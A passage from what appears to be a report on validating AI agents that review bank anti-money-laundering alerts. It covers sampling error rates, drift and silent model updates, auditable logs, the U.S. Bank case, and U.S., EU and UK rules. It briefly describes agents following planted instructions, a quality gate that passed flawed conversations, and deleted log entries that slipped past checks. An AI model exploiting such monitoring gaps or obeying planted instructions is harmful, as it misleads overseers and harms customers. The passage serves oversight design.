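Here r is the share of closures that reviewers call wrong, d is the share of real misses they recognise, and s is the share of sound closures they accept. Suppose r is 2% and d is 80%. The true miss rate is then about 1.3% if s is 99%, but zero if s is 98%. Telling 98% from 99% would take several hundred cases with known answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the reviewers are barely better than guessing. It is usually simpler to have a second expert check every closure that the first calls wrong.

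Replacing human reviewers with a second model is cheaper but risky. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food orders and has an automatic quality gate. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one set, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 3%, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if it crashed or failed one of a few fixed checks. A model that scored the conversations flagged many problems, including a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations in a larger set, but its notes had no effect on the gate. A bank can test for this fault by inserting cases it knows were wrongly closed and checking that each one raises an alarm.

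### When to withdraw the agent

The bank should decide in advance what will make it stop using the agent. For some events, one occurrence should be enough, such as the agent closing an alert outside its permitted task or following a planted instruction.

Misses are harder to handle, because even an acceptable agent has some. The invented bank's agent closes about 750 alerts a month, and 0.66% of them concern launderers. Suppose people check 50 of these closed alerts a month, and an update then raises the share that concern launderers to 3%. If the bank withdraws the agent after a single miss, it has a 78% chance of withdrawing it in the first month after the update, but it would also withdraw an unchanged agent in 28% of months. If it waits for two misses in a month, it would withdraw an unchanged agent in only 4% of months, but its chance of withdrawing the updated agent in the first month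 falls to 44%. A reasonable compromise is to check several hundred more closed alerts after the first miss and use the result to decide whether to withdraw the agent.

When a bank withdraws an agent, people have to take over new alerts and recheck those the agent closed since its last good validation result. A bank that has dismissed most of its analysts can't do this, so banks should include the cost of keeping some analysts in the cost of the agent.

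### Silent updates and other changes

If a bank checks a sample of the alerts an agent closed and finds no errors, that result applies only to the agent that closed them. If the supplier then replaces the model, even with one of the same name, the bank has checked none of the new agent's closures.

Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their models over the internet. DeepSeek kept one name for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine also offer names for particular versions, which a bank should use. But none lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its published safety tests. The technology to do this exists, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents.

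The evidence that particular versions of a model change without notice is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same test of one dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026, and concludes that the model had silently changed. However, the June result was exactly zero in all eight runs, which could also mean the test was faulty. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but ordinary variation between runs might explain that. A bank can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers and controlling the updates itself.

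*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of a fixed set of cases that get a different outcome from a new version of the agent. If 40 of 1,000 cases change, the drift is 4%. Accuracy might stay the same because the new version fixes 20 errors and makes 20 others, but the new errors affect different customers, so someone should read all 40 cases. The bank should also run the old version twice on the same cases. If 3% of its decisions change between runs, most of the 4% is noise. This measure can't detect a draft that got worse while the decision stayed the same. The bank also needs fresh cases, because the fixed ones gradually stop resembling current alerts.

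The bank can also detect unannounced updates by running some of the same cases every day. If an update changes 3% of decisions, a run of 100 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends this kind of continuous testing. It also recommends testing a new model and new instructions separately before combining them, so that the bank can tell which one caused a problem. The agent also needs retesting when the bank introduces new tools, policies or monitoring rules. Looser monitoring rules, for example, send the agent different alerts even if the agent hasn't changed.

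*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new version and reinstating it only after the bank has validated it again. That makes sense if the supplier has already switched the bank to the new version. If the old version is still available, the bank can keep using it while testing the new one.

### The alerts U.S. Bank chose not to see

Checking closed alerts misses activity that never raised an alert. Banks can look for such activity with below-threshold testing, in which investigators review a sample of activity that fell just short of triggering an alert.

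U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, did this and ignored the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank limited how many alerts its software could raise, which let it employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) adds that the bank cut the monthly limit for one of its monitoring tools from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

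From 2007 the bank tested samples of transactions that fell just below its limits for raising an alert. In November 2011, staff concluded that on average half of the transactions they had reviewed this way over the past year had led to a SAR, compared with about four SARs per hundred alerts at large banks generally. Some employees wanted to raise more alerts, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the testing. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million in 2018 for this and other failures, and later fined its former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

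When U.S. Bank re-examined parts of the period, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 SARs, or about 9%. This is much lower than the share found just below the limits, partly because the re-examination went beyond that activity. A bank therefore can't assume that the share just below a threshold applies to everything beneath it. It should test progressively lower thresholds until the suspicious activity it finds no longer justifies the extra investigations of innocent customers.

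An agent could bring back the same limit at a later step, because a bank with cheap triage but few investigators may be tempted to adjust the agent until it escalates only as many cases as they can handle. Many agents don't produce a score that would identify the cases just short of escalation, but the bank can instead review closed cases on which repeated runs disagree. It should review these in addition to the random sample, because repeated runs can also agree on a wrong decision.

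U.S. Bank had a rule that stopped some of its monitoring queries from raising a new alert within 90 days of the last alert, however suspicious the account became. A review of three queries in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. With a rule like that, an agent that wrongly closed one alert would also hide what the customer did over the next three months.

### Measuring harm

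The looser monitoring rules at the invented bank would look like an improvement if the bank considered only detection. A bank should therefore also set limits on harm.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers escalated | Experts judge a random sample of escalations; the bank reports the estimate per 1,000 innocent customers | The experts may share the agent's mistakes |
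| Repeat flags on one person | Customers escalated more than once and cleared each time | It leaves out people whom investigators wrongly reported |
| Accounts closed after an escalation | The bank links each closure to the agent's earlier decisions | Staff may record a different reason |
| Complaints upheld | Cases the customer won, at the bank or the ombudsman | Most affected customers never complain |
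| Time to correction | Days from a wrong escalation until the bank lifts restrictions and corrects the file | It leaves out errors that nobody found |

Repeat flags are particularly informative because chance would produce only about one in two years at the invented bank. If the bank finds 50, the agent is probably misreading something about those customers, such as a seasonal business. The bank doesn't need to know anyone's ethnicity to count repeat flags.

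### A log that an outsider can follow

An auditor or ombudsman should be able to reconstruct a decision without running the agent again, because the model, the customer's data and the websites it searched may all have changed. The log should therefore hold:

- the alert and the customer's data as they stood at the time
- the exact versions of the model, instructions, policy and tools, with their settings
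- every search in order, with what the agent entered, what came back, and any errors or retries
- the agent's original output, and how the software turned it into a decision
- what the reviewer saw, changed and decided, and when
- any later correction

The model's original output matters because software can record a decision the model never made. In the experiments that Khatchadourian analysed, the program filled in "investigate" when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer to a compliance alert. The logs didn't distinguish these entries from the model's own decisions. At a bank, a formatting error could put an innocent customer under investigation, and the log would wrongly show that the agent had found her suspicious.

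A log can also look complete when it isn't. Khatchadourian deleted searches from the records of 48 runs, and the records were still fully consistent with one another. A check for required searches detected the deletions in only half of the runs. Comparing the log with a separate record kept by the program that carried out the searches revealed all of them. A bank could test its own logs by giving 20 randomly chosen logs to someone who wasn't involved and asking what the agent looked at, what it didn't open and who made the decision.

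These logs would contain a lot of information about people the bank wrongly suspected, so the bank should restrict access to the logs and delete them when the law allows.

### Whether validation costs more than the agent saves

For a small bank, validation might use up the money the agent saves. A hypothetical bank's agent closes 9,051 alerts a year, work that would cost roughly $90,000 to $270,000 if people did it. If three experts each review 600 of those closures at the same cost per review, the bank spends a fifth of the saving. If it wants a 0.5% limit on the error rate for each of 20 combinations of alert type and customer group, it needs 12,000 closures. The agent produces fewer than that in a year, so people would have to check all of them.

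The number of closures a bank needs to check hardly depends on how many the agent makes. A bank with a million closures a year could have three experts check 12,000 of them for less than 4% of what it saves by using the agent. A small bank can accept looser limits, combine similar groups or let the agent gather documents while people decide. But it shouldn't let the agent close alerts alone without checking that this is safe, even if it can't afford the checks.

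U.S. Bank also thought validation was too expensive. The employee who ran its monitoring software prepared the validations himself and had a colleague sign them. He told the colleague that a proper independent validation would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Most banks that skimp on testing never receive a fine as large as the one U.S. Bank later received. The harm to innocent customers who lose their accounts is a better argument for validation, and the bank's calculation leaves it out.

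Many of the tests, such as repeated runs, reworded instructions and swapped names, are cheap because software can compare the results with little expert time. Suppliers could run the tests for planted instructions once for many banks, although each bank would still have to test its own tools. Expert judgement costs the most, so the bank should use more experts, larger samples and more separate limits where an error could do more harm. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), American supervisors now also tie the oversight of models to how much is at stake. The written task, the log, the recheck after each change and some random sample of closed alerts are worth keeping even in the smallest validation, because without them the bank wouldn't learn that it had misjudged the risk.

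## What law and supervisors require

No US rule specifies how a bank must test an AML agent or requires a person to approve the agent's decisions. The European Union will require human intervention in some of these decisions from July 2027, and British law gives customers extra rights when no person meaningfully reviews a decision. In all these places the bank is responsible for its agent's mistakes, but it is accountable mostly to the authorities for launderers the agent missed, and much less to innocent customers the agent flagged.

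### American guidance that leaves out agents

From 2011, large American banks tested their models under guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and a 2021 statement covered the use of that guidance for AML systems. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance and withdrew the statement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those they buy, but excludes generative and agentic AI, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving".

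The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce numerical estimates. This definition also excludes simple rule-based software. If a fixed rule raises an alert on the grocer, a statistical model scores her account and an agent decides what to do with the alert, the guidance covers only the statistical model, although the agent has the most influence on what happens to her.

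Even for the score, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden, and announced that the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Banks' use of agents is still regulated, though. According to *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, an article by the software vendor Cutover, banks should, under a footnote in the guidance, apply their own risk management to systems it doesn't cover. Banks must also still report suspicious activity and have their AML programmes independently tested. If an agent closes alerts on launderers, the bank can break the reporting rule, whether or not any guidance mentions agents. Reporting innocent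 customers in good faith doesn't break that rule.

Examinations have become lighter at smaller banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* describes AML examination procedures that took effect in February 2026 for banks with up to $30 billion in assets. Examiners can rely more on a bank's own independent testing if it is satisfactory, and check fewer transactions. If the bank's risk profile hasn't changed, they can also reuse their earlier conclusions about staff training. When a bank replaces analysts with an agent, its staff need to know how to catch the agent's mistakes, which the earlier training probably didn't cover. But the bank might argue that its risk profile is unchanged because it has the same customers.

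Under FinCEN's October 2025 answers on suspicious activity reports, a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file, or carry out a separate review after filing to see whether the activity continued. Skipping these reviews could help innocent customers, since each review is another chance to report them, and repeated reports can lead the bank to close their accounts. However, agents make the reviews so cheap that banks may do them anyway. A bank that stops documenting its decisions not to file would also find it hard to learn later why its agent didn't report a launderer.

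### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title is the administration's term for all AI, following an executive order that September, not just for unusually powerful systems. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance covers other models. The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. The examples in the last column of the table are invented.

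| Pillar | What examiners may consider | Example for an agent that reviews alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may close cash alerts but not sanctions alerts |
| Risk | What happens if its output is wrong | An innocent customer loses her account |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | A person approves every escalation |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive receives its error rates |
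| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Analysts take over when the bank suspends the agent |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Auditors re-examine a sample of closed alerts |

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the possible consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

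On this basis, an agent that closes alerts on its own should rank well above one that gathers documents. Agents that draft SARs are harder to place because they only assist, but their drafts leave the bank, and a false statement in one is very hard to correct. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists reversibility and the effect on customers among the factors a bank may consider. A careful bank would therefore probably put SAR-drafting agents in a higher tier than the OCC's example suggests.

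The OCC distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves each output before the bank uses it, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. OnePay's analysts are in the loop. An agent that closes alerts by itself could meet the looser "on the loop" description only if someone can intervene in practice, which is difficult for a manager who sees only monthly totals.

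Uses with more at stake may need more testing and more independent testers. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which suits AML work because launderers are rare. A bank may also reassess an agent after any material change, which should include a supplier's new model.

Most of these statements use "may" or "could" because the framework isn't binding. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It will still influence banks, because they now know roughly what an examiner might ask. A bank that can't explain what its agent is allowed to do, or who is accountable for it, will probably face difficult questions from examiners.

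But examiners have limited reason to ask about innocent customers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August the two agencies finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they look. Wrongly closing a grocer's account costs the bank almost nothing, so it is unlikely to count as a material risk. The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State supervisors, who oversee many smaller banks and most money-transfer companies, published an AI playbook for their own examiners in September.

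### What FinCEN proposes

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would change what supervisors expect of a bank's whole AML programme, whether or not the bank uses agents. The rule is meant to make programmes effective at combating crime, not merely compliant with technical requirements. Comments closed on 9 June, according to FinCEN's summary (2026). The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) described it alongside a matching proposal the Federal Reserve published in July.

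FinCEN distinguishes between establishing a programme (designing it) and maintaining it (carrying it out). A bank would need written policies, staff training, independent testing and a compliance officer in the United States. It would have to establish all this properly to benefit from the limit on enforcement to significant or systemic failures. Other federal supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before taking a significant action of their own.

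An agent's mistakes are more likely than a person's to count as systemic, because an agent that misunderstands one type of laundering may close every alert of that type, while a tired analyst who wrongly closes an alert has made an isolated error. The bank could argue that its agent misses no more launderers than its analysts did, but FinCEN's fact sheet gives no number for judging whether that is an adequate defense.

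Enforcement continues in the meantime. In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, the largest penalty it has imposed on a securities broker. Under the proposal, a bank could still be penalized if it knew its agent was missing money launderers and did nothing, much as U.S. Bank ignored its own test results.

A bank would get credit for using AI only if its tools "demonstrate the effectiveness" of its programme, so buying an agent isn't enough. FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information, but banks rarely hear which of their reports were useful. They may instead offer evidence that is easy to count, such as alerts cleared and hours saved.

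Nothing in the fact sheet gives a bank credit for fewer false alarms. The closest factor the director would have to consider is Congress's aim of extending financial services to people who lack them. A bank that used an agent to keep small charities as customers could cite this aim, and critics could cite it against a bank whose agent drove such customers away.

The proposal on independent testing could strengthen checks on agents in one way and weaken them in another. Testers would have to be independent of the AML function, so U.S. Bank's self-prepared validations would clearly fail. But testers also shouldn't substitute their subjective judgement for the bank's, and an expert who re-examines a closed alert and decides that the agent was wrong is using judgement. The sensible reading is that testers can find that an agent broke the bank's policy but can't rewrite the policy, so they would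 have to pass an agent that faithfully followed a bad one.

FinCEN also shares the industry's doubts about applying model-risk principles to AML programmes at all, so it seems unlikely to support a statement about agents similar to the 2021 one.

### Europe's conditions for automated decisions

The EU's new AML regulation deals directly with AI. From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) lets banks take decisions with automated systems on three conditions:

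- The system may process only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. They are decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report to the authorities.

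The limit on data may be a problem for agents that search the open web. Customer checks include continuous monitoring, so a bank could argue that this monitoring covers news articles, but nobody has tested that argument in court. A strict reading of the limit would exclude false accusations planted online, but also a web page showing that the grocer had a stall at the fair.

An agent could apparently still close an alert alone, because closing one is not on the list of decisions that need a person. Whether it could escalate one alone is less clear. If the agent's escalation automatically leads to a higher risk rating and more questions for the grocer, the bank has raised the level of checks on her, and a person should have intervened.

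The right to an explanation applies to "the customer", wording that includes companies, whereas data-protection law covers only individuals. The right's value will depend on how banks apply the exception for reports. If a bank reported the grocer and then closed her account, it could explain that her deposits were far above the expected amount without mentioning the report. It could also refuse to give any reason, on the grounds that doing so might reveal the report. The article doesn't name a body to hear challenges, so she might first have to take hers to the bank that made the mistake.

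The EU's AI Act offers these customers little protection. It imposes duties such as human oversight and record-keeping on a list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, but the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Money laundering is a different crime from fraud, but no other entry clearly covers a bank's AML agent. Under the Act, someone refused a loan with the help of an AI system will therefore have a right to an explanation, but someone suspected of money laundering will not. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, which matters here mainly if a bank uses the same system for lending.

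The Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. This ban has applied since February 2025 and may be relevant to these agents. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, banks that screen customers for money laundering should rely on objective, verifiable data. An agent that flags the grocer for four deposits should therefore fall outside the ban, but one that relied mostly on customers' age and nationality would be much more likely to fall under it.

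European data-protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Banks have often argued that the restriction doesn't apply because a person makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023 in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

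By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as the decision itself if analysts nearly always follow it. The ruling applies most directly when a vendor reviews alerts for a bank, because SCHUFA was also a separate company. For a bank's own agent, guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities lead to a similar result. Under those guidelines, a token review doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

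One exception to the restriction lets a country authorise automated decisions by law if it protects people's interests. The preamble to the data-protection regulation gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. Where the right to an explanation applies, the court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain clearly how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or authority must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

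### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

Britain loosened its version of the data-protection rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Banks can now automate most significant decisions, but must tell the customer about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks. These rights apply only where no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A bank can also withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention of crime.

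The FCA has said it doesn't plan special rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers. It also relies on a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of the business, including the officer who oversees a bank's money-laundering controls. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as "wait-and-see". It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection applies to AI and on what managers must know about the systems they are responsible for.

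In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly cover AI agents. Financial institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then match testing, human oversight and monitoring to the rating. The proposal resembles the OCC's framework but is addressed to the institutions themselves, which makes it harder for them to ignore.

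The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has been more concerned that banks will use too little AI. In September 2024 it told them to study whether AI could improve their monitoring for suspicious activity, and to submit a plan by the end of March 2025. A Hong Kong bank that refuses to use AI may therefore have to justify its decision.

The international standards leave these choices to each country. In a 2021 report, the Financial Action Task Force supported new anti-money-laundering technology but warned about tools whose results people can't explain. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published five principles for AI in 2022: legitimate purpose, proportionate use, technical expertise, accountability and openness. They are sensible, but they are the banks' own, and customers can't enforce them.

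### An account closed after a one-minute review

Suppose an agent recommends that the bank report the grocer to the authorities and close her account. An analyst approves this after a minute, and the bank closes the account.

| | United States | EU from July 2027 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable | The bank, and occasionally an executive | The bank | The bank and the responsible senior manager |
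| Is a minute enough? | No rule sets a standard for the approval | Only if the intervention was meaningful | If it wasn't meaningful, she gains the rights attached to automated decisions |
| Can she demand a reason? | Generally not, though the bank may give one | Yes, except about a report | Often, but a suspicion of serious crime can remove the right |
| Can she challenge the closure? | She can complain, but has no general right to a review | Yes, except in relation to a report | She can go to the ombudsman, and may also have rights under data-protection law |

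A customer can't demand to know in any of these places whether the bank reported her. According to Morrison Foerster, the joint statement of September 2026 confirms that a bank in the United States may tell a customer that an account closure could relate to suspected fraud, but it doesn't require the bank to do so.

The analyst who took a minute is unlikely to face a penalty, and the software's supplier answers mainly to the bank, under their contract. The bank could sue the supplier, but it would first have to discover the mistake and show what it lost. The bank loses very little from one grocer's account, even if the grocer loses a lot.

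The European condition will do little to protect customers if banks can satisfy it with quick approvals. At a minute each, an analyst could approve all 1,539 of the invented bank's yearly escalations in three and a half working days, and the bank could truthfully record a human decision on each. A supervisor could expose this by asking how often the analyst disagreed with the agent. If she approved all 1,539, of which 999 concerned innocent customers, her involvement was hardly meaningful. The grocer would see only her own case and could not tell a one-minute approval from a careful one unless the bank disclosed the log.

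### Whether detailed rules would help

The case against detailed rules is that they would become outdated and discourage useful tools. Guidance from 2011 could hardly have anticipated agents, and a rule requiring a year of testing for every new model would leave banks permanently using old ones. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have ways to make sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework partly supports him, since most of its pillars apply ordinary risk management to a new technology.

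Critics reply that the agencies exempted the systems they understand least. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, citing growing risks from AI, wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

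International criticism of American supervision gives both sides some support. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force and two other international bodies concluded that the country is falling short against money laundering. That makes it a risky time to limit enforcement. But FinCEN's proposed rule wasn't yet final, so the reformers can blame the shortfall on the old system, which they think rewarded paperwork.

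The critics are right about the gap, but a short set of rules could close it. The European conditions fit in one paragraph and don't mention any particular model or test. Requirements for a named person, a usable log and regular checks of closed alerts would still suit next year's agents. Vague guidance can also lead a cautious compliance officer to avoid a useful tool, for fear that an examiner won't accept it.

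Short rules also have a weakness, because people will argue about what words like "meaningful" require until a court or supervisor decides. In the meantime, a bank that wants to keep costs down has an incentive to choose the least demanding interpretation.
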